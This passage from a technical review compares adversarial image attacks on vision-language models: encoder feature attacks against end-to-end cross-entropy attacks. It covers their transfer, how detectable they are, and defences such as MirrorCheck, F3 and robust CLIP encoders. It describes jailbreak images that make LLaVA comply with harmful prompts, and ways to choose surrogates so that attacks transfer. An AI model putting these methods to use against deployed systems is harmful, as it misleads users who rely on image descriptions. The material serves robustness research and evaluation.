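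This is evidence against the claims that cross-entropy images can't transfer and that feature images transfer simply because of their loss. But the paper doesn't report how often the judge rejected captions of clean photographs. If it rejected 15 per cent of them, for example, the attack would account for only about 8 points of a 23 per cent rate. With rates this low, the two attacks may look equal because neither had much effect.

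The encoder attacks did better than the end-to-end attack when the victim models classified CIFAR-10 images. Qwen2.5-VL misclassified 47.0 per cent of the images under VT-Attack, 28.4 per cent under the end-to-end attack and 9.6 per cent with no attack. Kimi-VL misclassified 53.0, 28.0 and 13.4 per cent, respectively. Because a class name is a single word, optimising cross-entropy may have produced image changes that affected only BLIP-2's choice of that word. The gap could also be due to the attacks' different surrogate models.

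### Shared encoders, overfitting or an easier goal?

Feature attacks transfer better when the surrogate encoder is similar to the target's. When Zhang and colleagues changed GDA's surrogate, its success on LLaVA fell from 55.4 per cent with the matching CLIP to 36.6 with a smaller CLIP, 34.2 with SigLIP and 19.6 with DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP both learned by matching images to texts, while DINOv2 learned from images alone, so the type of training may matter more than whether the surrogate is a CLIP model. But sharing an encoder didn't help Schaeffer's images transfer, so encoder similarity can't fully explain why some attacks transfer and others don't.

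Another explanation is that end-to-end images overfit to one language model and prompt. Luo and colleagues found that images made with one prompt often fail with others on OpenFlamingo. But Schaeffer's images had to work with many requests and, in some runs, eight models, and they still failed on new models. If overfitting is the cause, images must be able to overfit even to a large set of requests and models.

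Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that end-to-end attacks often fail to transfer because the search has too much freedom. An image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ forms, compared with about $10^{100}$ for the short text strings that do transfer between language models. Finding an image for eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model, which supports this explanation.

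At a limit of 16/255, each colour value still has up to 33 options, which gives an encoder attack more than $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images to choose from, so the number of possible images doesn't explain the difference in transfer by itself. The limit may still matter because it makes the attacker choose between changes. In the earlier example with several encoders, the attacker preferred a change that helped a little on all of them to one that helped a lot on one. Schaeffer's search had no such limit, so it could perhaps fit a separate pattern to each of the eight models.

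Methods that reduce overfitting also greatly improve feature attacks. GDA's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 16.6 per cent of images with one CLIP encoder to 80.0 per cent when Zhang and colleagues used three encoders and varied the input between steps. Without these additions, a feature attack would look like another attack that fails to transfer.

The difference in goals seems to matter most. Gupta and colleagues note that the image attacks known to transfer had less demanding goals than Schaeffer's. Some only made outputs generally more toxic, and others, such as Zhao and colleagues', aimed at one output for one image. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference matters most. The difficulty extends beyond harmful requests, since Bailey and colleagues also failed to get transfer with other goals after optimising on two models.

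### What a fair test would hold fixed

The experiment proposed in the previous section, with the same surrogates, crops and budget for both objectives, would compare them on one goal. Separating the goal from the objective takes four attacks:

| Objective | Goal: describe a bus | Goal: answer "unknown" to everything |
|---|---|---|
| feature similarity | match a picture of a bus | match an image that already forces "unknown" on one model |
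| cross-entropy | make "a red bus" more probable | make "unknown" more probable |

Most of the published evidence is about feature attacks that imitate a picture and cross-entropy attacks that force a reply. These differ in both goal and objective, so it is hard to tell which explains the difference in transfer. The goal would explain it if both attacks in the table's first column transferred and both in the second failed, and the objective would explain it if transfer differed between the rows instead.

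The number of prompts must also be the same, because it is easier to find an image that makes a model answer "a red bus" to one prompt than one that makes it answer "unknown" to a thousand. The judge should score the victims' answers to clean images too, which would avoid the problem with the caption results above.

### Models without a separate encoder

Early-fusion models process images and text together in one network from the start of training, rather than using a separately trained encoder and projector. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) attacked Chameleon, then the only open early-fusion family. According to Gupta and colleagues, its adversarial images transferred poorly between Chameleon models.

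This makes it harder to attribute failed transfer to the projector alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently from each other for attacks to transfer, but they didn't test any early-fusion models.

Early fusion doesn't appear to protect a model from feature attacks. Both papers describe leading commercial models as early-fusion systems or as moving in that direction, and adversarial images made using CLIP encoders mislead many of those models. If the descriptions are right, feature attacks can transfer to a victim that has a different kind of encoder from the surrogate's, or no separate encoder at all. It may be enough that the victim recognizes roughly the same things in images. A direct test would need to run both kinds of attack on open early-fusion models.

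## Which attack is harder to notice?

People may notice an attack because the image looks wrong, an automatic detector flags it, or the answer looks suspicious. How visible the change is depends mainly on the perturbation budget, which can be the same for either objective. Detectors have caught most attacks of both kinds, though the tests used different models. The answers differ more between the two objectives. In published examples, captions under an untargeted cross-entropy attack often stay partly true, which makes the error easier to miss.

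### Measuring what a person might see

The usual budget limits the largest change to any one colour value. L2 distance measures the size of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

L2 distance does not depend on where the changes are. Raising all 338,688 values of the cow photograph by 4 steps out of 255 makes the picture very slightly brighter, and almost nobody would notice. Raising only the values in one 32 × 32 square by 42 steps gives exactly the same L2 distance but leaves a pale square on the cow.

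LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is meant to be closer to human vision. It runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the features at several layers:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l \odot (\hat z^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat z'^{\,l}_{hw})\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat z^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the feature vector at one position in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from an experiment in which people judged which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. The score is 0 for identical images.

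LPIPS is a feature distance, much like the loss in an encoder attack. This makes it a questionable measure of how noticeable adversarial changes are, because those changes are designed to move a network's features further than a person would expect. The problem may be smaller in practice, since LPIPS usually runs on an older and smaller network than the encoders under attack, and a change made for one network often has less effect on another.

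Zhao and colleagues used LPIPS to measure the visual difference caused by AttackVLM, their attack that matches a target's features. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 slightly more than doubled LPIPS, from 0.054 to 0.116.

### VEAttack and M-Attack side by side

Mei and colleagues compared images from VEAttack with those from M-Attack, the method behind most recent attacks on commercial models. Over 500 images, the average L2 distance from the original was 4.39 for VEAttack and 15.34 for M-Attack. M-Attack also left visible distortions, including word-like marks in a patch of sky. In another comparison, two other targeted attacks left outlines of fruit from the target picture on a green leaf. VEAttack's changes looked like faint noise with no recognisable shapes.

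VEAttack and M-Attack both optimise features, so comparing them doesn't show how feature losses rank against cross-entropy. They also differ in goal and access, since VEAttack is an away attack on the victim's own encoder and M-Attack is a toward attack on several surrogates.

The budgets probably differed too. Mei and colleagues don't give them for this comparison, but the distances are a clue. On a 224 × 224 image, an L2 distance of 4.39 corresponds to a typical change of 2.9 steps per colour value, and 15.34 to 10.1 steps. That would fit budgets of 4/255 for VEAttack and 16/255 for M-Attack, which are common settings for the two methods. VEAttack would then have used 72 per cent of its budget and M-Attack 63 per cent, so the larger budget would explain the whole gap in L2 distance.

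The shapes may depend more on the attack's goal than on whether it targets the encoder or the whole model. An away attack has no target picture to imprint. M-Attack needs a change that several encoders recognise in any random crop, and a faint drawing of the target would work well for that. An end-to-end attack that had to make many models describe a bus might leave a faint bus in the image for the same reason.

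### Distortion at the same budget

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured the distortion from several transfer attacks in a set-up with a budget of 16/255. They used peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is higher when the change is smaller. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{typical change per value}}$$

where the typical change is the square root of the average squared change. An attack that changed every value by the full 16 steps would score 24.0 decibels.

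| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Normalised L2 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA, the search used against Bard | 25.6 | 0.060 |
| AnyAttack | 26.4 | 0.053 |
| AttackVLM, three different encoders | 27.8–28.5 | 0.039–0.042 |
| M-Attack | 29.8 | 0.037 |
| VISTA | 30.2 | 0.031 |

Among feature attacks alone, the one with the most distortion changed the pixels about twice as much as the one with the least, by the L2 measure. VISTA has the lowest average distortion, but its changes may not be the hardest to notice, because it gets that average by making smaller changes in regions that matter less to the model. In the published examples, it concentrates the perturbation on areas like a parrot's beak and plumage, where a person is also likely to look.

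The table doesn't include an end-to-end attack with cross-entropy. But there is little reason to expect a big difference in L2 distance if both objectives use PGD with the same budget, step size and number of rounds, because PGD's steps have a fixed size. The patterns could still differ in ways people notice, and a fair test would show people both versions of the same photographs.

The budget an attacker needs matters more in practice, and it depends on access. Attackers with LLaVA's weights, or just its encoder's, could do severe damage at 2/255, but attackers without the victim's encoder need much larger changes. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy let VISTA query the victim before the attack, its success rate on GPT-5 was 26 per cent at 4/255, 82 per cent at 8/255 and 97 per cent at 16/255. Barely visible changes rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the success rate was 1 per cent at 4/255,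 no more than 5 per cent at 8/255 and 70 per cent at 16/255.

### Redrawing the picture from the caption

A detector can look for attacks that people miss. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, propose one that checks whether the model's description fits the image:

1. Ask the model to describe the image.
2. Give the description to an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, and have it draw a new picture.
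3. Run both pictures through one or more image encoders and compute the cosine similarity of their features.
4. Flag the original if the similarity is below a threshold.

If the model describes the cow as a cow, the generator draws another cow and the two pictures have similar features. If an attack makes the model describe a red bus instead, the generator draws a bus, which doesn't match the photograph. Fares and colleagues compare the two pictures, rather than the photograph and the text, because models that match images to text often miss word order and the relations between objects.

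They tested this on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images at a time, so guessing would be right half the time. They also tested a version that picks the generator and encoders at random and slightly perturbs the encoders' weights. The other detectors in the comparison were CIDER (no relation to the caption score CIDEr), which checks how the match between image and text changes when a diffusion model removes noise, and JailGuard, SmoothVLM and DPS, which alter or crop the image and check whether the answer changes. These are the percentages of images that each detector classified correctly:

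| Victim | Attack | MirrorCheck | Random version | CIDER | JailGuard | SmoothVLM | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | features, towards a target | 96 | 95 | 84 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| BLIP | features, towards a target | 90 | 93 | 81 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| BLIP-2 | features, towards a target | 93 | 94 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 86 |
| Img2Prompt | features, towards a target | 79 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
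| MiniGPT-4 | features, towards a target | 66 | 67 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| BLIP-2 | features, away from the clean image | 98 | 95 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 95 |
| LLaVA | cross-entropy, untargeted | 82 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| OpenFlamingo | cross-entropy, untargeted | 81 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 84 | 86 |

The targeted feature attack is AttackVLM, the away attack is the one Dong and colleagues used on Bard, and the cross-entropy attack is Schlarmann and Hein's.

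MirrorCheck did better on most of the feature attacks than on the cross-entropy attacks, but its worst result was also on a feature attack, and no victim model was attacked both ways. The other four detectors did about as well on cross-entropy attacks as on feature attacks, which is some evidence that cross-entropy images aren't harder to detect in general. All four beat MirrorCheck on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, although Fares and colleagues write that MirrorCheck consistently beats other methods.

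The MiniGPT-4 result suggests that these figures can make a weak attack seem stealthy. If an attack fails and the description is still right, MirrorCheck has nothing to find, yet the test counts a miss. In one of the tests with the random version, the average similarity between original and redrawn pictures was 0.73 for clean images and 0.50 for attacked ones on BLIP-2, compared with 0.65 and 0.57 on MiniGPT-4, so the attack evidently changed MiniGPT-4's descriptions less.

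Feature attacks pose a particular problem for this kind of detector, because the defender may compare the pictures using the same encoder that the attack was made on. This is probably why MirrorCheck, tested on UniDiffuser, was right 92 per cent of the time with one CLIP encoder but only 37 per cent with another. Averaging over five encoders raised the latter figure to 87 per cent.

False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. With the better of those two encoders, MirrorCheck caught 91.7 per cent of attacked images and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of clean ones. If one uploaded image in a thousand were adversarial, then out of 100,000 images it would correctly flag about 92 and wrongly flag about 8,500, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. The check took about 15 seconds per image. Faster image generation cut that to 1.2 seconds but made detection slightly worse.

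### Repairing the image instead

A purifier tries to undo the attack, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, do this by adding more noise. Their method uses attention, the weights that the language model gives to each image token as it starts its answer. An attack changes these weights, and the researchers found that random noise moves them part of the way back. F3 works as follows:

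1. Add random noise to the suspicious image and record the attention weights for this noisy copy.
2. Compute how each pixel of the suspicious image should change to bring its own attention weights closer to the copy's.
3. Make the change in one step, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

F3 defends against attacks with a feature-similarity objective that pulls the image's features toward a target. The repaired image looks noisier than the attacked one because F3 can change pixels by up to 32/255.

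On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a suite of end-to-end attacks at 16/255 cut the VQAv2 score from 76.2 to 17.2 per cent, and F3 raised it to 54.9. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attacks cut the score from 80.5 to 22.7, and F3 raised it to 47.6.

On InstructBLIP, the F3 repair raised the score on attacked images from 24.9 to 54.7 per cent but lowered the score on clean ones from 76.0 to 63.3. At those rates, applying it to every image would raise the average score only if at least about 30 per cent of them were adversarial. It makes more sense for images that a detector has already flagged.

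F3 was tested only against end-to-end attacks. It might do less against an encoder attack, since correcting the model's attention is of little use if the features it attends to are scrambled. But it's not clear that F3 works by correcting attention. In a simpler version, Zhang and colleagues got a score of 46.2 per cent with noise of up to 16/255 in the reference copy, and 44.6 per cent with noise of only 2/255, even though the fainter noise had brought the attention no closer to that of the clean image. Using the clean image's true attention gave 45.9 per cent. The added noise may work by disrupting a fragile perturbation, in which case it could work on encoder attacks too.

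### What the wrong answers look like

In Mei and colleagues' three captioning examples, the cross-entropy attack left parts of the true caption in place, while VEAttack made the caption describe a different scene. They attribute this difference to the fact that the cross-entropy attack targets the output's words, while VEAttack targets the features used to produce them.

Under VEAttack, the model's captions still read like ordinary captions. On COCO, the attack cut their SPICE score, which measures whether a caption names the right objects, attributes and relations, by 87 per cent. It cut their ROUGE-L score, which counts shared word sequences, by only 46 per cent. The content was almost all wrong, but ordinary phrasing like "a man sitting on a" probably survived. Mei and colleagues don't report these measures for the cross-entropy attack, so the three examples are the only basis for comparing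 the two attacks here.

This pattern also has exceptions. Schlarmann and Hein's cross-entropy attack also produced captions of unrelated scenes and, at a larger perturbation budget, some incoherent ones. V-Attack, a feature attack, tries to change only one object. The form of the error seems to depend on the attacker's goal and the perturbation budget as well as the loss.

Short answers can change without anyone noticing or being harmed. In the F3 paper, the strongest attack changed 99.5 per cent of InstructBLIP's answers, but the model still scored 15.7 per cent. Nearly all of that score must have come from new answers that were also acceptable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a street lamp with a sign on it, where "streetlight", "light pole" and "sign" all count as correct.

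### Who is reading the answer

For a reader who can see the image, an error in a partly true caption is harder to notice, which gives the untargeted cross-entropy attack the advantage. Someone looking at a photograph of three cows will reject "a bear at a table" at once but might well accept "two brown cows in a field". MirrorCheck probably has a similar weakness, since a drawing of two cows and a photograph of three are likely to have similar features.

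A blind person asking about a photograph can't make that comparison, and neither can a program that receives only the caption. Nothing in a false caption such as "A red bus on a city street" shows that it is wrong, so the reader has to rely on context. With context, a replaced scene is again easier to catch than a wrong detail. Someone who has just photographed a tin of soup will doubt a description of a bear, but has no reason to doubt one that gets only the flavour wrong. Text on a web page can give an agent similar context, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation. Without any context, a replaced scene may pass unnoticed and mislead the reader about everything in the picture.

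A targeted attacker can choose an error that fits the context, such as a false but believable date for a carton of milk. Cross-entropy is better suited to this because it lets the attacker control the model's exact wording. A feature attack that imitates a picture lets the attacker choose the scene, but gives less control over a detail like the date.

Asking a second question may expose an encoder attack more easily than an end-to-end one. When Mei and colleagues used cross-entropy to spoil LLaVA's answers to VQAv2 questions, its captions for the same images kept about half their score. A user who first asked for a general description might get a fairly accurate one and then trust the false answer that followed. VEAttack also ruins the captions, so asking for a description would usually show that something was wrong to a user who could see the picture or already knew what was in it.

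## Does a robust vision encoder protect against both?

Replacing LLaVA's CLIP encoder with one trained to resist attacks weakens both end-to-end and encoder attacks, though it stops neither completely. The replacement also makes the model somewhat worse at describing ordinary images. Images optimised on a robust encoder do far more damage to other models than those optimised on standard CLIP, so publishing a robust encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate.

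### Training against the attack

Adversarial training repeats two steps:

1. Keep the encoder's weights fixed and run PGD on a batch of images to raise the training loss.
2. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

Together, the steps approximate a single problem, in which $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

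*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. Once the search has found the worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbation, so step 2 can treat the perturbation as a constant. In practice, PGD finds a perturbation with a fairly high loss, but not necessarily the highest.

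The trainer has to choose $J$, and the options are the same two that an attacker has. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses cross-entropy over class names. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the encoder's summary vector for an image and $g(t_k)$ CLIP's vector for the text "A photo of" followed by class $k$. With $s_k(x)=\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t_k))$ and $y$ for the correct class, the loss is

$$J_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}$$

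FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*, uses squared error. It compares the altered image's vector with the one that a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, gives for the clean image:

$$J_{\text{FARE}} = \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

FARE needs no labels because the original encoder supplies the target, so any collection of photographs will do. The new encoder can replace CLIP in a finished model because the worst-case loss also covers $\delta = 0$. If that loss is low, the new encoder gives nearly the old vector for the clean image, and the projector and language model receive roughly what they were trained on.

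TeCoA's loss gives no such assurance, because it compares the vector only with the ImageNet class names and ignores the vector's length. An encoder could output (6, 8) where CLIP gave (3, 4) without changing TeCoA's loss, while FARE's would rise by 25. Squared error's sensitivity to length is probably a handicap in attacks on patch tokens, but it is useful here.

This argument has a gap for LLaVA, however. Schlarmann and colleagues compute FARE's loss on the class token alone, but LLaVA reads the patch tokens, which the loss doesn't directly keep close to the original encoder's. In early experiments, using all the tokens took more memory and computation and brought no improvement. The evidence that a FARE encoder fits into LLaVA therefore comes from the model's performance rather than from the definition of the loss.

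For both methods, Schlarmann and colleagues trained each encoder for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per batch, which took about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train CLIP. They used each method to train one encoder with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255.

### Results against end-to-end attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues put these encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B, changed nothing else, and ran their ensemble of end-to-end attacks on the result:

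| Encoder (training budget) | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard CLIP | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 44.2 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 53.6 | 31.0 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 50.9 | 35.3 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 57.1 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

The robust encoders help a lot, but an attack at 4/255 still cuts the model's caption score by more than half. FARE does better than TeCoA on captions, and the two are about equal on VQAv2.

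Protection against forced sentences was much more complete. With standard CLIP, all 150 attempts to make LLaVA output a chosen string succeeded. With either encoder trained at 4/255, no attempts succeeded, even with an attack budget of 4/255 and 10,000 rounds. With the encoders trained at 2/255, 2 to 3 per cent succeeded at that budget. FARE's training never involved a language model or a target sentence, so this is good evidence that training against a feature objective can protect against cross-entropy attacks.

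The result for jailbreak images is less clear. With no attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful prompts using standard CLIP and 13 using FARE. Images optimised against each version raised these counts to 24 and 15 respectively at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255, so a large enough change to the image still makes the FARE version comply more often. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

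### What the protection costs

The robust encoders lose some accuracy on ordinary images. These are Schlarmann and colleagues' scores with no attack:

| Task | Standard CLIP | FARE (2/255) | FARE (4/255) | TeCoA (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 88.3 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| TextVQA (%) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |
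| Classification, 13 datasets (%) | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| EuroSAT satellite images (%) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 22.5 |

With FARE, the model's caption scores fall modestly, but its score for reading text in images falls by a quarter. Every robust encoder does badly on satellite photographs, where guessing would score 10 per cent. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust CLIP on natural variations in images, across classification, segmentation and question answering. Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most cases, so resistance to tiny deliberate changes evidently doesn't carry over to natural variations.

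Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The 4/255 version of FARE lowers the CIDEr score by 13 points on clean images and raises it by 38 on images attacked at 4/255, so it improves the average only if more than about a quarter of all images are adversarial. But this calculation understates the defence's value, because a slightly worse caption does much less harm than a sentence an attacker chose.

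### Successors bring back the text

Many later methods use text in training again, in a richer form than class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the training with higher-quality text. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses enriched descriptions to generate the training attacks, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) returns to the kind of image–text matching used to pretrain CLIP.

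Most of this work measures classification, which doesn't show how a complete vision-language model would answer under attack. The method in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) beat FARE by about 24 per cent on attacked images and lost about 3 per cent on clean ones. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods on clean images, and its own method leads on most scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept FARE's loss and found that it also works for larger CLIP encoders.

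Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, did test LLaVA. Their method, DAFT, adds a caption loss to FARE's squared error. The caption loss rewards the encoder when the altered image is closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They trained every encoder on COCO and attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B end to end:

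| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard CLIP | 121.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| TeCoA | 90.9 | 41.3 | 32.9 | 19.9 |
| FARE | 107.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 | 28.3 |
| DAFT | 105.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 30.6 |

DAFT gains two or three points over FARE under attack but loses about as many on clean images, so it is closer to a different trade-off than a clear advance.

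The ablation is more informative because it separates the two objectives. At 2/255, the average score on two caption datasets was 39.2 with squared error alone and 30.1 with the caption loss alone. Using both gave 41.5, but combining squared error with class labels gave only 26.3. The feature objective therefore contributes the most. Adding full captions raises the score slightly, and adding class labels lowers it.

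Wang and colleagues' attack was somewhat weaker than the one in *Robust CLIP*, probably because it had no targeted runs. At 2/255, it left standard LLaVA with 7.7 per cent accuracy on VQAv2, compared with 2.9 per cent in *Robust CLIP*. They also didn't test DAFT against an encoder attack on LLaVA.

### Results against encoder attacks

Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. These are the COCO scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B, next to those from Schlarmann and colleagues' end-to-end ensemble on the same encoders:

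| Encoder | No attack | End-to-end ensemble, 4/255 | VEAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 25.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 48.6 |

With FARE, LLaVA keeps nearly half of its clean score under an encoder attack with twice the perturbation size used in training. The end-to-end ensemble does more damage with a perturbation half that size. FARE also beats TeCoA by a much wider margin under VEAttack than under the ensemble, which makes sense because FARE is trained against a feature attack. However, FARE's training attack uses squared error on the class token, while VEAttack uses cosine similarity on the patch tokens.

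But an attacker can lower this model's score below 48.6 within 8/255. When Mei and colleagues gave LLaVA with FARE the images they had made on TeCoA, the score fell to 25.1. The same happened on OpenFlamingo, where the score was 22.6 with images made on TeCoA and 36.4 with images made on FARE itself.

This should be a warning sign in any robustness test. The images made on TeCoA lie within the same budget, so an attacker with the victim's own encoder could have found them. The direct attack must therefore have missed images much more harmful than the ones it found. Perhaps 100 rounds are too few against FARE, or the images that move FARE's patch tokens furthest may not be the ones that most change the caption. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

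A stronger encoder attack also lowers the scores. In the supplement to the PA-Attack paper, Mei and colleagues compared it with VEAttack on both robust encoders:

| Attack | COCO, TeCoA | COCO, FARE | TextVQA, TeCoA (%) | TextVQA, FARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 43.9 | 51.1 | 16.5 | 22.2 |
| PA-Attack | 25.8 | 47.5 | 10.6 | 14.1 |

The perturbation budget isn't given, but it was probably below 8/255, because VEAttack did less damage here than in the earlier test. TeCoA looks fairly robust against VEAttack but much weaker against PA-Attack. FARE stays robust on captioning but loses much more performance on TextVQA.

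### Robust encoders make better surrogates

Mei and colleagues' transfer test at 16/255, in which images made on standard CLIP had little effect on most models with other encoders, also included images made on TeCoA and FARE. These are the COCO scores:

| Images made on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| standard CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
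| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made on FARE cut Qwen-VL's score by 27 per cent and MiniGPT-4's by 91 per cent. Images made on standard CLIP at 8/255 barely transferred to LLaVA with FARE, which scored 100.4, very close to its clean score.

Mei and colleagues argue that a robust encoder ignores faint, superficial patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that carry meaning. Other models use those features too, so the attack tends to transfer to them. An attack on standard CLIP can instead rely on patterns that matter only to CLIP. Attacks that imitate a real picture may transfer well because they also change meaningful features.

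Their direct evidence is a set of heatmaps showing how far the patch tokens move during an attack. Images made on standard CLIP barely moved FARE's tokens, which explains well why ordinary attacks fail on FARE. Images made on FARE moved standard CLIP's tokens a long way, and Mei and colleagues describe this movement as the greatest. Yet at 8/255 those images left LLaVA with standard CLIP at a score of 38.7, while images made on CLIP itself left it at 3.7. Since more movement went with less damage, the size of the movement can't be the whole explanation. The heatmaps also don't cover MiniGPT-4's encoder, where the effect on captions is largest.

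Research on image classifiers offers broader support. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks, especially targeted ones, transfer better when made on robust classifiers, and attributed this to robust features being more universal. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same across a varied set of models, and transfer was strongest from one robust model to another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) extends the finding to vision-language models. Its maps show that robust encoders are sensitive to compact, meaningful regions of an image, while ordinary encoders are sensitive to broader, noisier regions.

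*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) showed that attacks can also transfer through brittle features that people don't notice, if two models have learned the same ones from similar data. Transfer therefore doesn't require meaningful features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no correlation between the robustness ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and how well attacks made on them transferred. This suggests that more robustness isn't always better for the attacker, but it doesn't contradict the comparison with standard CLIP, because every model in the ranking had some defence.

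*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers with mild adversarial training make good surrogates. It explains that this training makes a model smoother, so its gradients depend less on quirks of one image, but the gradients also need to stay similar to those of the victims. On this account, FARE trained at 2/255 might be a better surrogate than FARE trained at 4/255. If meaningful features matter most, the 4/255 version should do at least as well. Both encoders are public, so this would be easy to test.

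Mei and colleagues tried only the encoder attack. An end-to-end attack on LLaVA with a FARE encoder would also be worth trying, since a robust encoder should push that attack towards meaningful changes too.

### Can one test stand in for the other?

In principle, a defence that limits feature changes limits both attacks. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can move the features LLaVA uses by more than $r$, and that the loss on the answer changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement. Then for any attack

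$$|\text{change in cross-entropy}| \le L\,r$$

Protecting the answer to one question doesn't necessarily protect the features that other questions depend on, which may be why training on class names protects LLaVA's captions less well than training on features does.

The bound depends on an accurate value of $r$, and PGD can't guarantee that it has found the largest movement. If $L$ is large, even a small movement in the right direction can still change the answer. A failed encoder attack is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from cross-entropy attacks. A failed cross-entropy attack is somewhat better evidence of safety from encoder attacks, because it searches directly for damage to the model's answers, but only for the questions in its loss and only if the search was thorough.

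A sound evaluation of a robust encoder would therefore attack the complete defended model in several ways:

- **End to end**, with several correct answers as labels, targeted runs and enough rounds that more of them make no difference.
- **Through the encoder**, on the patch tokens as well as the class token, with more than one distance measure and with a guided attack such as PA-Attack.
- **With images made on other robust encoders**. Images made on standard CLIP are no substitute. At 4/255, end-to-end images made on ordinary LLaVA left the FARE version with a score of 105.3, and a direct attack left it with 40.9.

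The evaluator should run every attack at the same budgets, including some above the training budget, and keep the worst result for each image. For LLaVA with FARE at 8/255, this would lower the score from 48.6 to at most about 25, even without an end-to-end attack.
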